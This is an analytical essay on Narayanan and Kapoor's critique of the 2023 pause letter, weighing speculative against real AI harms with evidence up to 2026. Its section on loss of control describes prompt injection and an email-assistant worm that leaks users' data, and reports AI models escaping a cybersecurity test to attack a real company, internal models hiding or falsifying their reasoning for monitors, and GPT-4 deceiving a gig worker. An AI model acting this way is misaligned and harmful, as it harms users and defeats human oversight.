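# AI Snake Oil's critique of the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training

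## The pause letter and the post that answered it

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to steer new technologies away from large-scale harm, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked the companies that train the most powerful AI systems to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, replied in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, with *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed that AI carries serious risks, but argued that the institute had picked a speculative version of each one and proposed a remedy that fits AI badly. No company paused, and a year later Aguirre (2024) wrote for the institute in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up.

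GPT-4 is a large language model, an AI system that learns to produce text by training on vast amounts of it. During training, the model predicts each next word or piece of a word in passage after passage, and a computer adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the word that actually came next more probable. Further training, in which people rate the model's answers, teaches it to follow instructions. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4, had released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by January 2023 more than 100 million people were using it (Murray, 2023). GPT-4 followed in mid-March. It could hold a conversation, compose songs and summarise long documents, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, and rival companies were hurrying to release their own products.

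Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), which reprinted the letter for philosophers, noted that the institute lists reducing existential risk among its aims. The body of the letter contains the idea but not the phrase, which appears only in the titles of works in its notes.

### What the institute asked for

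The letter called on all AI labs to immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include every key actor, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly.

The institute wanted labs to step back from a race toward "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities", meaning models whose inner workings nobody can read and that develop abilities nobody planned. It said explicitly that it did not want to halt AI development in general. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), first posted on 31 March, added that products already on the market could stay there and that the request concerned a very small number of companies.

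The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to Reuters that the phrase was unclear. In its FAQs, the institute proposed measuring power by the total computation used in a training run, so that a pause could apply to every run above some threshold. On the same page, it restated the request as covering models "larger than GPT-4", which is a slightly different criterion because a model can become more useful without becoming larger.

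The institute argued that advanced AI could change the history of life on Earth but was not being developed with enough care. It said labs were racing to build systems that even their makers could not understand, predict or reliably control. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and to limit how fast the computing power behind new models grows. The institute replied, "We agree. That point is now."

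The letter's rhetoric rests mainly on four questions, and Narayanan and Kapoor built their reply around them. Should we let machines flood our channels of information with propaganda and falsehood? Should we automate away all jobs, even the fulfilling ones? Should we develop nonhuman minds that might one day outnumber and outsmart us, make us obsolete and replace us? Should we risk losing control of our civilization? The institute argued that unelected technology executives should not make these decisions, but did not answer the questions one by one. It also argued that nobody should develop powerful AI until there is good reason to be confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable.

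The letter called for labs and independent experts to write shared safety protocols during the pause. Outside experts would audit these protocols, which were meant to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A note cites the OECD's AI principles as precedent, but their standard is weaker, requiring that a system pose no "unreasonable safety risk". The letter also called for research to refocus on making existing systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy, among other qualities.

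Developers should also work with policymakers on a list of governance measures:

- regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks and similar tools, to tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption to come

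Much of this would bear on the AI products of 2023 as well as on anything more advanced.

The letter says the governance work should run "in parallel" with the rest. But Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, wrote that these measures should be in place before labs train even larger models, and the Future of Life Institute's FAQs acknowledge that the work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Together, these statements imply a pause much longer than six months, which the letter's wording, "at least 6 months", allows. The FAQs instead emphasize the hope that a short pause would help build the political will for the remaining work.

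The institute also argued that society had paused dangerous technologies before. Its note lists human cloning, changes to the human germline (genetic changes that children inherit), gain-of-function research (experiments that give a pathogen new abilities) and eugenics. The FAQs add the halt biologists called to recombinant DNA experiments before the 1975 Asilomar conference, but neither the note nor the FAQs mention nuclear weapons.

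### Who wrote it and who signed

The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. Bengio leads the Mila research centre in Montreal and has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Russell, a Berkeley professor, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. The other signatories learned of the letter only when the institute asked them to sign.

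Headlines about the letter, such as Fortune's (2023), focused on Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The Musk Foundation is a major donor to the institute, and some people suspected Musk of trying to slow a competitor down. Max Tegmark, a physicist and the institute's president, called the suspicion "hilarious" and told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter.

The rest of the list is more mixed than the coverage suggested. It includes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist known for doubting what language models can do. It also includes people from the industry, such as Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of the image-generation company Stability AI, and several researchers at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. The institute conceded that not all the signatories fully agreed with the letter.

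The number of signatures depends on the date of the count. The letter is dated 22 March 2023 but became public about a week later. Someone shared it on social media before the embargo ended, and others maliciously added the names of people who had not signed. Daily Nous counted over 1,100 signatures on the night of Tuesday 28 March, and Narayanan and Kapoor wrote "over 1,000" in their post. On Friday 31 March, Reuters reported more than 1,800, while Akhil claimed over 30,000 in the Future of Life Institute's bulletin. The larger figure probably included unchecked names, because the institute's PDF of 5 May gives 27,565. By the first anniversary, Aguirre was citing more than 30,000, and in August 2026 the letter's web page showed 31,810.

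### The reply

The newsletter's index page, AI Snake Oil's *AI safety*, dates the post to 29 March 2023 and credits it to Kapoor and Narayanan. They took about a day to answer the letter, though the letter is dated a week before the post. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* also gives 29 March as the date of Bengio's signature.

Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton and directs its Center for Information Technology Policy. Before turning to AI hype, he studied how websites track their visitors and was among the first to show that machine learning absorbs cultural stereotypes from its data. Kapoor, his doctoral student, worked as a software engineer at Facebook before coming to Princeton in 2021, according to Princeton Engineering's *Sayash Kapoor*. Both men had worked mostly on systems already in use.

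Snake oil is an old American name for fake medicine, and Narayanan and Kapoor say their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, calls out dubious and harmful applications of AI "deployed here and now". They published a book under the same title in September 2024. A year later they renamed the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, after their April 2025 essay, because they wanted to write more about the medium-term future and less about the present. In March 2023 they were still focused on the present. Three weeks before the letter came out, they had written about a language model leaked from Meta and argued that disinformation was not limited by the cost of producing it. They rely on that argument in the new post.

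The post opens with the institute's four questions and a concession. Misinformation, the effect on labor, and safety are three of the main risks of AI, Narayanan and Kapoor write, so on the headings there is no quarrel. Their complaint is that under each heading the institute describes a futuristic danger and passes over the form of the problem that is already hurting people. They set the two side by side three times:

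- campaigns of deliberate disinformation, against errors that spread because people trust AI tools too much
- the end of all jobs, against the exploitation of workers and a shift of power to a few companies
- existential risk, against security holes in the chatbots of the day

The post draws only three pairs from the four questions because it combines the two about existential risk, one on nonhuman minds and the other on losing control of civilization.

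Throughout the post, AI Snake Oil also argues that the institute exaggerates what language models can do, which flatters the companies it wants to restrain, and that talk of distant catastrophe draws attention and resources away from present problems.

The last part of the post criticizes the letter's remedy, which Narayanan and Kapoor see as an attempt to contain AI by limiting who may build or hold it, as with nuclear weapons or human cloning. The institute's own list includes only cloning, and the nuclear comparison is Narayanan and Kapoor's interpretation. They hold that language models are too cheap and too easy to copy for containment to work, and would rather have governments regulate the applications under rules for product safety and consumer protection. They don't discuss the institute's list of governance measures. This is a real omission because two of those measures, liability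 and certification, are ordinary tools of product safety, and the two sides may agree on them more than the post's tone suggests.

### Two works on both reading lists

The letter and the post both refer to two papers from 2021. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, criticizes the drive toward ever larger language models. The "parrot" is a system that strings together plausible sentences without reference to their meaning. *Ethical and social risks of harm from language models*, by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, sorts the dangers of such models into types. The institute cites both papers in the letter's opening sentence as evidence that AI can pose "profound risks to society and humanity". AI Snake Oil recommends both as further reading, and credits Bender, Gebru and their co-authors with thinking carefully about real-world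 risks well before most others did.

The institute's notes come from the PDF of May 2023, but Narayanan and Kapoor almost certainly saw the same ones in March. The text that Daily Nous reprinted on 29 March matches the later version, though it omits the references. Two days later Reuters counted 12 cited pieces of research, and the first note in the PDF lists 12, including work by every cited researcher whom Reuters named. In their post, Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the institute's use of OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, a report that appears in the May notes too.

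The institute's note and the post cite the two papers alongside very different works, though. The note lists them with Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* and similar works, and seven of its 12 titles deal chiefly with the control of AI far more capable than GPT-4. The only other item in the post is a Twitter thread in which Bender criticizes the hype in the letter. Both sides therefore accepted the same survey of what language models can do wrong, but they disagreed about which works to cite with it and which dangers a government or a company should deal with first.

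DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* insisted that the harms of AI are present ones and follow from the acts of people and companies. It backed some of the institute's proposals, including watermarking, but found these "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", in a passage that Techdirt quotes. Other researchers on the institute's list were divided. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose cited paper concerns present and near-future AI, objected that AI need not reach human-level intelligence to worsen existential threats such as nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, stood by the letter. Tegmark defended the citations to Reuters by saying that citing people means claiming they endorse that one sentence, not the letter.

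## What makes a harm speculative or real

Narayanan and Kapoor never define "speculative" or "real". Their post uses the words as headings for three pairs of harms, starting with "Speculative harm 1" and "Real harm 1", and readers have to infer what they mean from the arguments under each heading. The test for whether a harm is speculative or real differs between those arguments.

### Propaganda, or errors that people trust

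The institute's concern about propaganda is that language models produce text for almost nothing, so people who want to spread lies can automate the work. In AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that distributing disinformation is the hard part, and cheap text doesn't help much with that. They add that open models good enough to write disinformation had been around for a while, but nobody had seen a prominent campaign that used them.

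The harm that AI Snake Oil calls real can occur without anyone trying to spread disinformation. Language models learn to produce plausible statements, which may or may not be true, and people believe them because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. The best example it gives is the technology site CNET, which used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them. The other example, a viral Twitter thread about a dog that survived because ChatGPT gave the right diagnosis, is weaker. AI Snake Oil claims that nobody hears about the many cases in which a wrong diagnosis hurt someone. That may well be true, but it infers this from how news travels and cites no such case.

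In December 2024 the two men checked their prediction about propaganda. For *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they examined all 78 uses of AI that WIRED had collected from that year's elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. They estimated that each of the other 39 would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, using a video editor or a voice actor. One famous case was a robocall in which a clone of President Biden's voice asked people in New Hampshire not to vote. It played a fixed recording, which an impersonator could have made about as easily.

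The sample includes only known fakes, so it would miss any that fooled everybody. Estimating the cost of each fake separately also doesn't address the institute's worry, which was about a flood of them. Kapoor and Narayanan respond that people seek out falsehoods that fit what they already believe, so extra supply mostly competes for the same partisans. They concede that this applies best to close, polarized races, where voters already have all the misinformation they want.

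*Generative Propaganda* (2025) disputes their explanation. It reports that influencers, political consultants and other creators tend to make their use of AI obvious or promotional to avoid legal trouble and reputational damage, and that social context largely determines whether content catches on. It criticizes Kapoor and Narayanan, among others, for overemphasizing cost and distribution. If it is right, the restraint of 2024 came partly from people with more to lose than a foreign government's operatives.

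OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* disclosed two such operations on 8 October 2026. In one, Russian operatives set up a fake research center in Latin America. Much of what it published was original work by local staff who apparently did not know whom they worked for, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. In one report they said they had posed as a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Polish news story about one event led a member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on Bandera's admirers. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes this as apparently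 the widest-reaching operation OpenAI had found, and people handled nearly all of the distribution.

The Iranian operation fits the post's argument less well. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to pitch and polish their articles, and placed almost 100 articles, mostly in small outlets. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had made the prose authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a few years earlier such an operation would have struggled a lot more. Better writing helped the operation distribute its articles, whereas the post treats distribution as a separate problem.

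Still, these campaigns have mostly had modest reach. LAist reported that Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said in May 2024 that AI did not solve the propagandists' main problem, which is distribution. In August 2026, OpenAI described another elaborate Russian campaign that seems to have reached relatively small audiences. But OpenAI sees only its own users, and some of its information comes from operatives boasting to their bosses.

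There is less evidence on careless reliance than one would expect for the first harm Narayanan and Kapoor listed as real. The best recent figure comes from SWE-chat, a dataset of programmers' sessions with AI coding tools. Code that people took from the AI without supervising it introduced security vulnerabilities at nine times the rate of code that people wrote alone. The programmers had volunteered their records, so they may not be typical. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the figure in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (June 2026), where they also play down the viral stories of unsupervised AI agents deleting company databases, arguing that such stories spread because the behavior is unusual. They say that whether careless use in high-stakes work is increasing remains "one of the most critical data gaps we have today", so three years after their critique they still could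 not say how large the harm was.

Relying on a faulty tool causes harm when people don't check its output, but such reliance isn't always careless. In a 2025 remark quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Narayanan observed that an error-prone AI is still helpful if checking its output takes less time than doing the work.

### The end of all jobs, or a worse deal for workers

Narayanan and Kapoor thought the evidence that AI would eliminate all jobs was poor because it relied on GPT-4's scores in exams designed for people, which are a poor measure of how useful a model is at work. They expected a subtler harm, a shift of power from workers to a few companies. Companies that built text-to-image tools had used artists' work without paying or crediting them, and workers who filtered toxic content for ChatGPT had earned less than $2 an hour. They pointed out that a pause on new models would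 help neither group, and suggested taxing AI companies to fund the arts.

Both examples had already happened by March 2023, but the claim they illustrate is a prediction that AI tools "will shift power away from workers". Two cases of companies treating people badly do not show that power has shifted from workers to companies, so part of this real harm was also a forecast.

Economists have since found a change in employment that fits neither heading. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, summarize the August revision of their paper *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which uses the payroll records of millions of US workers. They see no economy-wide loss of jobs. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, however, employment fell about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026 in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, and grew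 about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest, up from a 15% shortfall a year earlier. The shortfall comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before generative AI was widely used, and national surveys show a smaller one. But the gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer jobs, and it kept widening well after interest rates peaked. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mostly complements the worker. AI probably accounts for some of the gap, but nobody can yet say how much.

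Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic about the labor market in their essay on software engineers. They argue that if capable AI caused mass layoffs, the layoffs would have shown up in software engineering, the profession where AI is furthest along. Since March 2025, New York's layoff notices have included a box for employers to tick if AI contributed to the layoffs. In the first full year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none ticked it. By late May 2026, one had.

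Narayanan and Kapoor divide software work into deciding what to build, writing it, and checking and answering for the result. They argue that AI has sped up only the writing, and cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents increased lines of code eightfold but software releases by just 30%. The "and won't" in the essay's title is a forecast that depends on this explanation holding as models improve. The essay also cites Federal Reserve economists who estimate that employment of software engineers is growing about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the Stanford group that this effect comes through hiring.

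All this is evidence against the claim that AI will end all jobs. It also counts against the post's two headings, speculative and real, because neither covers AI taking some jobs from some people at the start of their careers. That loss is much milder than the one the institute asked about, but it is closer to the institute's question than to the post's answer about power.

### Loss of control, or insecure chatbots

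Narayanan and Kapoor agree that somebody needs to think about AI's long-term impact. But they treat the fear of losing control of civilization as science fiction, and they consider security flaws in products people already use to be more pressing.

The flaw the AI Snake Oil critique refers to is now usually called prompt injection, an attack in which text that a language model reads makes it act against its user's or operator's wishes. A model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, so it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from quoted text. By March 2023, users had already gotten nearly every chatbot on the market to reveal confidential details.

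An assistant that can read email and act on it gives attackers more ways to do harm. For example, a stranger sends an email containing a hidden instruction. When the assistant reads the email to summarize it, it follows the instruction and sends its owner's private data to the stranger. If the instruction also makes the assistant forward the email to everyone in the address book, other assistants will read it and do the same, and the attack becomes a worm, which spreads from one system to the next on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor warn of hacked assistants, system shutdowns and such worms. Most importantly, they write, none of this requires a leap in capabilities.

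They set a higher bar for existential risk in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (July 2024). A forecaster could defend a figure such as a 10% chance of extinction in three ways. The first is to count similar cases, as car insurers do, but extinction through AI has none. The second is to calculate from a theory. This works for asteroids because scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones, but nobody has a comparable model of how AI and its governance will develop. That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction through AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median professional-grade forecaster put it at 0.38%. An AI expert at the 75th percentile gave a figure at least 100 times that of a forecaster at the 25th.

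The essay uses a thought experiment to show why track records don't settle who is right. One forecaster always states the true probability of an event. Another does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and their scores on those questions are almost the same. If each forecaster answered different questions, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better one would score higher under the logarithmic scoring rule, a standard way of grading forecasts. If both answered the same questions, most of the noise would cancel and roughly a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough, but nobody has a record that long either.

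A reader of the essay objected that if nobody can estimate existential risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase it. They answer in a footnote that people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That is a reasonable principle of government, but it has no bearing on how large the risk is. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends forecasts as a way to hold people accountable, since anyone can track who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for milestones such as economic impacts, but they deny that skill at predicting milestones carries over to predicting extinction, and the tournament gives no reason to think it does.

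### Three meanings of "real"

Someone who calls a harm real may mean that it is already happening, that existing models could cause it, or that there is good evidence for it. Here is how the post's harms stood on each count in March 2023:

| Harm | Already happening | Possible with existing models | Well evidenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written disinformation campaigns | no prominent case | yes | no |
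| Errors that people trust | yes | yes | in single cases |
| The end of all jobs | no | no | no |
| Unpaid artists, underpaid filterers | yes | yes | yes |
| Power moving to a few companies | in part | yes | no |
| Loss of control of civilization | no | no | no |
| Chatbots leaking confidential details | yes | yes | yes |
| A worm spreading through assistants | no | yes | the flaw, but no worm |

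The post classifies the disinformation campaign and the worm inconsistently. By its own account, existing models could write disinformation, but it classifies the campaign as speculative because nobody had seen one on a large scale. Nobody had seen a worm either, but the post classifies that harm as real because existing models were vulnerable to one. The two harms would be in the same category whether "real" meant already happening or possible with existing models.

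Narayanan and Kapoor probably meant that a harm is speculative when it depends on a step that nobody has shown to work. Every step needed for a worm was already visible in 2023, since chatbots obeyed hostile text and companies were connecting them to other software. A successful propaganda campaign still lacked one step, which was reaching an audience. Existential catastrophe is the most speculative harm because it depends on several unproven steps. This is a sensible test, but it makes "speculative" a matter of degree, and it has to be applied again whenever the models change.

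In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a cybersecurity test and attacked a real company, causing limited damage. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers call this the first real-world case of loss of control. Willison's headline for it was "science fiction that happened". The incident belongs on both sides of the post's third pair of speculative and real harms because it was both a loss of control and a security breach, though it was very far from the loss of a civilization.

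Four months later, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported from more than two dozen sources that many staff no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. In internal tests the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control, and some had shown patterns of hiding their reasoning or writing a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some sources think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The sources are anonymous and outsiders can't inspect the tests. Even so, trouble controlling models in tests is already happening, while the idea that models will outwit everyone for good is still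 a prediction.

Better models don't make every speculative harm real. Newer models write far better propaganda than GPT-4 did, but most of the campaigns that use them still struggle to find an audience. Existential risks, though, have to be addressed before the harm is under way. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize in their 2024 essay that such risks are "necessarily somewhat speculative", because by the time there is concrete evidence it may be too late.

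The institute is partly to blame for the confusion. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the letter but complained that it mixed two kinds of worry that require very different approaches. Propaganda and lost jobs are problems within society, while losing control of the future could end it. Mowshowitz was confident that the institute had mixed them on purpose, since a pause in training was the only readily available step that would help prepare for dealing with either. He counts AI-written propaganda among the ordinary harms whether or not it has arrived, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's post puts it under the same heading as extinction.

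The letter's mixing of harms also affected its standard of proof. Its demand for confidence in positive effects covers jobs as well as survival, and Mowshowitz feared that this came close to a ban. He would have required certainty before development that a new system can be contained and poses no existential risk, and a published risk assessment before deployment.

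## Whether warnings of catastrophe inflate AI and distract from present harms

Speculative harms can still deserve discussion, but Narayanan and Kapoor also claimed that the Future of Life Institute's way of discussing them made things worse.

### Criti-hype and GPT-4

In AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor called the letter an example of criti-hype, criticism of a technology that accepts and spreads its makers' exaggerated claims about its power. Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology, coined the term, and the writer Cory Doctorow was already discussing it in 2021, according to Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*. Doctorow mocks the idea that Meta has a "mind-control ray" for making people buy things, because investors pour money into the company based on that idea. A critic who warns the public about the ray is repeating the claim that attracts those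 investors.

Narayanan and Kapoor objected to the sentence "Contemporary AI systems are now becoming human-competitive at general tasks", for which the institute cited OpenAI's own report on GPT-4. OpenAI had launched the model amid much publicity about its marks in the bar exam and the US medical licensing exam, the kind of evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor distrusted. Exams work for people because a candidate who passes usually has other abilities that the exam doesn't test, such as noticing inconsistencies in a client's story, but a language model can pass without having those abilities.

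In its FAQs, the Future of Life Institute answered the charge of hype with stronger claims than the letter's. It wrote that AI systems were "already human-competitive at a very wide variety of tasks", and it assumed that AI able to rival the best people at almost any task was possible and would come sooner than many expected. It acknowledged that it might be wrong. For readers who still saw hype, it gave three examples of danger: researchers had used a drug-discovery model to design biochemical weapons, GPT-4 had tricked a gig worker into solving a test meant to keep bots out, and someone had died by suicide after talking to a chatbot. These are reasons to worry about AI, but they don't show that any model could rival people at general tasks, and the drug-discovery model could do only one thing.

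Some of the letter's signatories agreed with the criticism. Marcus found the letter "definitely too hypey" about how soon general intelligence would arrive, but signed it despite that reservation. In *The Open Letter Controversy*, he explained that he still considered language models unreliable and nowhere near general intelligence. He feared them because companies were releasing them at enormous speed with almost no regulation. A weak product can do a great deal of damage if enough people rely on it, so the danger could be real even if the letter was hyped.

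Marcus's reasoning doesn't fit the letter's remedy well, though, because the institute wanted to stop training and he was worried about release. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Mowshowitz quotes, asked signatories who had been ridiculing these models until a week earlier why GPT-5 wouldn't be smarter and therefore safer, if the trouble with GPT-4 is that it is too stupid. Marcus seems to have noticed the mismatch. He would have preferred a proposal he had written a month earlier with Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian member of parliament, for a temporary ban on wide deployment but not on research.

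The institute's description fits the AI of late 2026 much better than it fitted GPT-4. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compares models with skilled people on the same tasks. A model's "time horizon" is how long those people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon had been about an hour in March 2025 and was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

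Narayanan and Kapoor have meanwhile been studying how reliable AI agents are. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5. Each model attempted 165 research tasks that involved browsing the web and handling files, and 26 simulated customer service tasks, five times each. If *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, the model's consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 when it always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. The team also reworded the instructions, made the tools fail, and asked the models how confident they were.

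Over those two years, accuracy rose far more than reliability. Overall reliability improved moderately on the customer service tasks and barely on the research tasks. Recent models were better at matching their stated confidence to their success rate, and they broke the rules less often. But their results still varied from one attempt to the next, and rewording an instruction could make many of them perform worse. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of tasks cover only a small part of what AI agents do, and that they ran each set with only one kind of supporting software. Their sample also doesn't include models from autumn 2026 or later.

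These results are compatible with METR's. Suppose a model completes half of all 27-hour tasks. It might complete the same half every time, which is a consistency of 1, or have even odds on every task, which is a consistency of 0. METR's time horizon would be the same either way, but an employer could safely hand over half the work to the first model and would have to check everything the second one did. So Narayanan and Kapoor can still reasonably argue that test scores overstate what people can delegate. This is a much smaller complaint than their 2023 one, because a model that finishes three days of skilled work even half the time is a very powerful tool.

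It is less clear how general the progress is. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the speed-up is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models by trial and error because a computer can check the answers. Progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much, though METR sees improvement on hard-to-score tasks too.

This doesn't make the institute's sentence true of GPT-4. Two years after the letter, the best models' time horizon was still only about an hour, so GPT-4's must have been shorter. The institute did write "becoming", and as a forecast the sentence has held up very well. But Narayanan and Kapoor were right that exam marks a company chose to publish were weak evidence for it.

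### Who gains from the alarm

According to AI Snake Oil, alarm helps AI companies by presenting them as "creators of otherworldly tools" and giving them an excuse for secrecy. If the great danger is propagandists getting hold of a model, its maker can justify locking it down, and OpenAI had already given this as one reason for revealing so little about GPT-4. University researchers then can't examine the model, and the security flaws that concerned Narayanan and Kapoor go unfixed. Techdirt's *It's Good That AI Tech Bros Are Thinking* draws a comparison with Facebook, which gained more control over its users' data as a result of demands for privacy after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The article predicts that rules against frightening AI will similarly favor a few supposedly trustworthy firms.

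OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 began before the letter came out, so the letter can't have caused it. The institute also asked for outside audits and more transparent systems, which would have given at least some outsiders access to the models. Still, some signatories did want access restricted. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, interviewed early signatories for a course at MIT. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, told them that very large models needn't be open to the public at all. Phillip Isola of MIT, a lifelong supporter of open-source software, was deeply uncomfortable about whether to release such models openly. Others favored more openness, such as the technology executive Alessandro Perilli, who wanted regulation to let people scrutinize training data.

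Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase by advertising the technology. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry. They point out that industries with something to hide, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played their risks down. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's staff agreements kept them from warning regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted the public to be afraid would have little reason to impose such terms.

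The events of autumn 2026 were a better test, because the companies' leaders began issuing warnings themselves. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) traces the episode to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, largely agreed, and on 12 September he published an essay arguing that the industry must slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that "we need to pace the frontier". Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay.

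Many people took this for a business ploy, and the idea of criti-hype explains why. A chief executive who warns that his product may soon be too powerful to control is also telling customers and investors that it is very powerful. All four men were talking about an industry-wide slowdown, which would leave each company's position much the same, so they gave up nothing by agreeing in public. A company that held back a finished model while its rivals released theirs would be much more convincing.

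However, some of the people raising the alarm had nothing to sell. Coxon had given up a job at Anthropic, and the employees who told Mills in November that their companies' strongest models were unsafe to release spoke anonymously. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so he could criticize it freely, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody really knows how to estimate it.

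Samrat X and Sharma conclude that the AI bosses may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may also kill everyone. Both can be true, so the charge of self-interest has no bearing on how dangerous the models are, though it is a good reason to look for evidence from people who don't profit from the answer. This doesn't weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's critique, because they objected to the letter's effects and not to anyone's motives. They make a plausible case about secrecy but have very little evidence for their case about flattery.

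### The distraction claim

AI Snake Oil describes fears about losing control of civilization as having "sucked up the oxygen and diverted resources" from pressing risks. To get from there to a complaint about the letter, one needs three premises:

- Attention, money and lawmakers' time for AI are limited.
- The letter moved some of them toward distant catastrophes.
- They would otherwise have gone to present harms.

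Few people dispute that attention is limited, but it is hard to know where it would have gone without the letter. A newspaper reader who spent ten minutes on it might otherwise have read about AI and artists' pay, or about football. The letter might also have interested some people in AI and led them to read about artists' pay. Even specialists don't reliably turn to present harms on their own. Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarizes a 2024 complaint by Vinsel, who coined the term "criti-hype", that academics who publicly decry the injustices of technology tend to study the latest hyped invention, which few people use yet and which isn't causing the harm.

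Narayanan went further on Twitter, where he called the worries "valid long-term concerns" but said they had been "repeatedly strategically deployed to divert attention from present harms" (quoted in Techdirt). "Strategically" implies that somebody means to distract. That accusation isn't in the post, and the tweet doesn't name anyone who did it. An accidental distraction would do just as much damage, so the argument is stronger without the accusation.

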